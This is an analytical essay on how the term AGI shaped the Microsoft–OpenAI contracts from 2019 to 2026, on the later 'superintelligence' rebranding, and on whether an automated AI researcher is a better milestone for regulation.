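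## What happened when contracts and company goals depended on the term

For nearly seven years, Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology depended on whether OpenAI had built AGI. The two companies could leave the term vague while AGI seemed far away, but as OpenAI's models improved, billions of dollars came to depend on who could declare that OpenAI had built it.

### 2019: a licence for everything short of AGI

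In July 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI and became its exclusive cloud provider. OpenAI needed money for computing power but thought that building a product would change its focus, so it planned to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them (OpenAI, 2019). Greg Brockman told Fortune (2019) that OpenAI had "the option but not the obligation" to license any given technology. By keeping AGI out of these licenses, OpenAI could take Microsoft's investment and still promise that its most powerful system would benefit everyone.

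The announcement described AGI as a system that could master a field of study as well as the world's experts, and master more fields than any one person. OpenAI's charter, published a year earlier, defined AGI by economically valuable work. The two tests differ because a system could master physics, law and medicine and still do little of the world's paid work. The charter's test is also hard to apply before companies put the AI to work. The Daily Star's *OpenAI's AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* asks how anyone could measure an AI's economic value if legal or ethical concerns slow its use.

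By 2023 OpenAI's website said that the six members of its nonprofit board would decide when it had attained AGI. Such a system would be "excluded from IP licenses and other commercial terms with Microsoft", according to VentureBeat. This meant Microsoft would have kept its rights to earlier models but lost rights to the most valuable one, so OpenAI stood to gain from declaring AGI early, while Microsoft would have benefited from a late declaration or none. Some Microsoft executives had objected in 2019 that the clause was arbitrary and unenforceable, according to Jin (2025), in *OpenAI's Future with Microsoft Hangs on the Limits of AI Intelligence*. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, agreed to it because the company was so far behind in AI.

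OpenAI's board would have struggled to use its power to declare AGI and cut off Microsoft, whose computers OpenAI ran on. When the board fired Sam Altman in November 2023, Microsoft offered jobs to all of OpenAI's employees, and hundreds said they would go. The board took Altman back five days after firing him, according to Piedmont Exedra (2026), which covered the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit.

### 2023: AGI as $100 billion in profit

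Microsoft invested another $2 billion in 2021 and $10 billion in 2023, according to Quartz (2026). Under the 2023 agreement, OpenAI would reportedly achieve AGI only when its systems had "the ability to generate the maximum total profits" that its earliest investors could receive. OpenAI capped those investors' returns, and the maximum came to about $100 billion. The definition comes from a report by The Information, based on documents that OpenAI gave investors, which Willison (2026) quotes in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*.

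This makes sense as an investment term, because Microsoft would lose its access only when OpenAI could pay its early investors everything it had promised them. The finance columnist Matt Levine had imagined such an ending in 2023, in which OpenAI's board would pay the investors their capped return, say "bye" and go back to working for humanity.

A profit threshold is also easy to check. Accountants already calculate profits and auditors review them, so even companies that distrust each other can agree on the figure. But profit depends on prices, costs and competition as well as on how good the AI is. When OpenAI cut Astra's price, it earned less on each sale, but the model was no less intelligent. OpenAI also loses money while selling one of the strongest models. A company with a popular chatbot and a steady profit of $10 billion a year would have made $100 billion in total after ten years,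 even if the chatbot never improved.

The reported wording is harder to apply than a plain profit target, because it required the *ability* to generate the money. At the time, OpenAI did not expect an annual profit until 2029, according to The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns*, so $100 billion in actual profits was probably many years away. But OpenAI could have argued much sooner that a new system would eventually earn that much, and the companies would then have been arguing about a business forecast.

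The public did not know about this threshold for about a year. In July 2024, Fortune (2024) still quoted OpenAI's website as saying that the board would determine when the company had attained AGI. Both rules could have applied, since a board can decide whether a company has passed a financial test. But anyone who read only the website would have expected the board to judge what the AI could do.

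It is also uncertain how much Microsoft would have lost. One of The Information's sources said that Microsoft would get everything OpenAI developed by 2030, whether or not it was AGI. But Jin reported in June 2025 that Microsoft was still trying to secure access to the technology after AGI, suggesting that it did not yet have that access. Nadella testified in May 2026 that Microsoft had no rights to post-AGI technology under the initial agreements and gained them only in 2025, which supports Jin's account.

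### October 2025: a panel of experts

In 2025 OpenAI wanted to turn its for-profit arm into a more conventional company, and it needed Microsoft's consent. OpenAI could have lost as much as $10 billion if it did not complete the change by the end of the year, according to *OpenAI has an AGI problem*. Microsoft wanted either the AGI clause removed or exclusive access to OpenAI's technology even after AGI. The talks went so badly that OpenAI reportedly considered an antitrust complaint, according to Landymore's *Nonsensical Benchmark Hacking*. The title is how Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, described companies awarding themselves an AGI milestone. An AGI declaration would have cost Microsoft money, which gave him a reason to object, but the objection is still reasonable.

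OpenAI (2025) announced that, under the agreement of October 28, an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI. Microsoft kept its licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, including any that came after AGI. A verified declaration would still have ended Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue and its access to the company's confidential research methods. Microsoft's exclusive rights also lasted only until AGI. Nolan (2025) concluded that Microsoft had kept most of what it found valuable.

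OpenAI still had a good reason to declare AGI early, because doing so would save it money on its payments to Microsoft. OpenAI paid Microsoft 20% of its revenue, according to *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft*. If that share applied to all revenue, it came to about $2.6 billion on 2025 sales and would be about $10 billion a year at the November 2026 rate. Microsoft stood to gain from delay, but less than before, because it owned about 27% of OpenAI and so would have had a claim to roughly a quarter of whatever OpenAI saved. A declaration would also have lifted a limit on the computing power Microsoft could use if it built AGI with OpenAI's technology.

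The research rights are the part of the agreement most relevant to the race. They covered models that OpenAI meant only for internal use, so declaring AGI could have cut Microsoft off from those models just as they began to speed up OpenAI's research.

The panel protected Microsoft because OpenAI could no longer decide alone whether it had reached AGI. But the companies did not disclose who would sit on the panel, what criteria it would use or what AGI meant, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI*. In a joint podcast, Altman and Nadella had no shared definition either.

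Experts cannot verify AGI without a definition, and they disagree about the definition at least as much as companies do. Panellists who shared Blaise Agüera y Arcas's view would have verified AGI years ago, but those who agreed with Demis Hassabis would not have verified it yet. The choice of panellists would largely have determined the verdict, so the companies would have fought over the panel's membership instead. With published criteria, each side could at least have known in advance what evidence would count, and outsiders could have checked the verdict.

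The old profit test could not have continued unchanged, because it relied on "the maximum total profits" and investors' profits are no longer capped. OpenAI's *Our structure* says that all shareholders now own ordinary stock, which rises in value with the company. The companies may have kept $100 billion as a fixed threshold or written a new test, but they didn't tell the public which.

### February 2026: "AGI definition and processes are unchanged"

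On February 27, 2026, OpenAI announced new investors and partners, including Amazon. The same day, OpenAI and Microsoft said in a joint statement that their contract's definition of AGI and the process for deciding whether OpenAI had achieved it had not changed (OpenAI, 2026). The companies still did not publish the definition.

The statement about investors mentioned AGI because of Amazon, which competes with Microsoft in cloud computing and planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, according to Directions on Microsoft (2026). Microsoft had the exclusive right, until AGI was reached, to host the basic service through which software developers use OpenAI's models. Microsoft stood to lose the same things as in October, and the same panel would decide whether AGI had been reached. But OpenAI now had more to gain from an early declaration, because a second large cloud company was ready to sell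 its models. Microsoft hinted that it might dispute the Amazon deal but did not take legal action.

### April 2026: dates replace AGI

Two months later the companies changed the terms again. OpenAI (2026) announced on April 27 that its payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress".

| What Microsoft had | October 2025 terms | April 2026 terms |
|---|---|---|
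| Licence to models and products | Through 2032, including after AGI | Through 2032 |
| Exclusive rights | Until AGI | None |
| Share of OpenAI's revenue | Until the panel verified AGI | Through 2030, up to a cap |
| Access to confidential research methods | Until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first | Not mentioned |
| Limit on compute when using OpenAI's technology to build AGI | Until OpenAI declared AGI | Not mentioned |

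The announcement doesn't mention AGI. Willison and Directions on Microsoft both took the phrase about technology progress to mean that the clause was no longer in effect. In September, Brockman said that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract, which supports their reading.

OpenAI immediately got much of what an AGI declaration would have given it, most importantly the freedom to sell its products through any cloud company. In return, it gave up the chance to stop paying Microsoft early. If those payments were $10 billion a year, a verified declaration at the start of 2028 would have saved OpenAI about $30 billion by the end of 2030, ignoring the cap. Microsoft lost its exclusive rights, but it gained payments that no declaration could end and stopped sharing its own revenue with OpenAI. Under these terms, neither company now gains from declaring AGI early or late.

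OpenAI announced the "AGI era" just over four months after these terms. Under the October rules, a formal declaration would have called in the panel and put billions of dollars at stake. By September, a declaration no longer had those consequences. The change may have made Brockman bolder, but GPT-6 Astra was also far better than the spring models, so the timing alone doesn't show which mattered more.

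### From AGI to "superintelligence"

Altman called AGI "not a super useful term" in August 2025. Two months later he agreed to a contract that relied on the term, as The Decoder points out. Around the same time, Meta and Microsoft each named a new AI unit after superintelligence.

Marketing best explains the switch to "superintelligence", at least for Meta, which was trying to hire researchers away from more successful laboratories. The word names a more ambitious goal than AGI, and OpenAI had not spent years associating itself with it, as it had with AGI. Progress is a weaker explanation, because no company had built a superintelligence and Meta took up the word when its best model was well behind the leaders'.

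Microsoft's contract barred it from pursuing AGI on its own until October 28, 2025. Mustafa Suleyman announced the superintelligence team in November, after the restriction had ended, which makes it less likely that Microsoft chose the new name to get around the contract.

It is more plausible that OpenAI is escaping a commitment, because it has made the most promises about AGI. It has not withdrawn its mission to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, or its charter, which sets out what it will do if a rival gets close. But if AGI is an "irrelevant marketing term", as Altman said in 2026, it is hard to show that OpenAI has broken a promise about it. This weakens the promises, whether or not he intended it to.

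The word "superintelligence" has also become less clear. Meta offers everyone a personal superintelligence, while its chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, finds it hard to imagine people keeping control of a superintelligence "1000x smarter and more capable than humans in every field" (quoted in Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). Presumably the personal superintelligence Meta offers is something less powerful.

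### The order to call AI "Super Intelligence"

On September 29, 2026, President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", or SI, in their letters, websites, reports and policy documents. He signed the order on the same day as the separate White House accord with AI companies, according to Compton (2026) in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*.

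Trump had proposed the name at the United Nations a week earlier, arguing that "artificial" made the technology sound fake. He then asked his followers on Truth Social to choose between "super intelligence" and "superior intelligence", and 65% of more than 50,000 votes went to the first. The order mentions no other consultation, according to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026).

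The order justifies the new name on the grounds that today's systems far exceed what people imagined when the term "artificial intelligence" first came into use. But it defines SI as whatever US law already calls artificial intelligence, which includes any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals people have set. A spam filter predicts which messages are junk, so it counts as Super Intelligence under this definition. A definition that matched the order's reasoning would have to separate frontier models from spam filters. The order also gave Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to draft a new definition for Congress.

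The order also doesn't release anyone from a commitment, because it exempts existing rules, contracts and grants. It is best understood as marketing for the technology. Politico, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Signs Order Renaming AI to 'Super Intelligence'* (2026), called it an attempt to rebrand AI "amid calls to rein in its development". Musk and Mark Zuckerberg have begun to use the new term, according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact* (2026).

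Agencies have mostly complied, though not consistently. The State Department describes one programme as its flagship effort on Super Intelligence, then uses "AI" four times later on the same page. The Energy Department announced awards for Super Intelligence in science, but half of the 12 projects it listed have "AI" in their names. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered state agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence". Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman, said Congress would reserve "SI" for frontier language models that have reached or come close to superintelligence.

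Lieu's usage would preserve a distinction that lawmakers may need. In early December Senator Bernie Sanders called on Congress to ban superintelligence. In the older sense of the word, the ban would apply to machines that nobody has yet built, but in the executive order's sense it would cover spam filters, film recommendations and much of the software the government already uses. A careful bill would define its own terms, but voters and officials could still understand "ban superintelligence" in very different ways.

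### What the self-improvement argument needs

AI that can do AI research, which the loop requires, could come before or after AGI, depending on the definition. OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, but when The Information reported the $100 billion profit threshold, the company did not expect its first annual profit until 2029. On those dates, it could automate its research before earning any of the $100 billion. Automated research could also come before AGI as the charter defines it, because AI researchers do a tiny part of the economy's work. The reverse is also possible, since AI could do a great deal of valuable work, such as handling most of the world's invoices, contracts and customer complaints, while people still chose every important experiment.

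Automated research and AGI could be more closely connected if good research judgement depends on broad understanding. A system able to choose research goals might then be good at most other mental work, and the two would arrive at about the same time. Some models are excellent at mathematics but poor at understanding simple requests, which is some evidence against this, but those models don't yet set research goals.

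The later part of the argument for racing depends on more general AI, because a company cannot dominate its rivals with AI that only improves AI. The company also needs AI that can design products, run factories or persuade governments. A specialised research system might build that broader AI, but rivals could catch up while it did.

"Automated researcher" is a better milestone than AGI for the self-improvement loop. It refers to one job that people at a few companies already do, so the AI can be compared with them. It is also directly connected to how fast AI improves, which is the effect that matters.

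The phrase is still vague, however. Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said they would "define what that means" when the time came, according to The Decoder. The Decoder describes the goal as a fully autonomous researcher, but in 2026 OpenAI described a system working under human supervision, which is a very different milestone. "Researcher" could also mean a competent new graduate or one of the best scientists in the field, the same ambiguity that makes "human level" hard to apply.

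A company could make the milestone precise with a test. For example, it could give the AI last year's model, a fixed amount of compute and three months to improve it without human help, then compare the improvement with what its own researchers achieved under the same conditions. The comparison would be unfair if the AI had already read about the researchers' methods, a problem Epoch AI ran into with newer models in its smaller test. The experiment would also be expensive, and few outsiders have the chips or the access to repeat it.

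The result would be a number, which would help anyone writing rules. Under the AGI clause, a single yes-or-no decision could have ended billions of dollars in payments, so both companies had a strong reason to fight over the definition. A law could instead, for example, require outside inspection when AI achieves a quarter of the researchers' improvement and stricter controls at three quarters. Companies would still argue about results close to those thresholds, but less would depend on each argument.

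Someone other than the company would also have to judge the result. OpenAI stood to gain from declaring AGI early when doing so would have ended its payments to Microsoft, but it would gain from declaring it late if reaching AGI brought regulation. METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic show that outsiders can do much of this work, though a regulator would need to publish more of its evidence.

Microsoft and OpenAI eventually replaced AGI in their contract with the years 2030 and 2032. Dates work for payments and licences, but a government that wants to act before AI can improve itself without human direction cannot rely on one, because nobody knows when that will happen.
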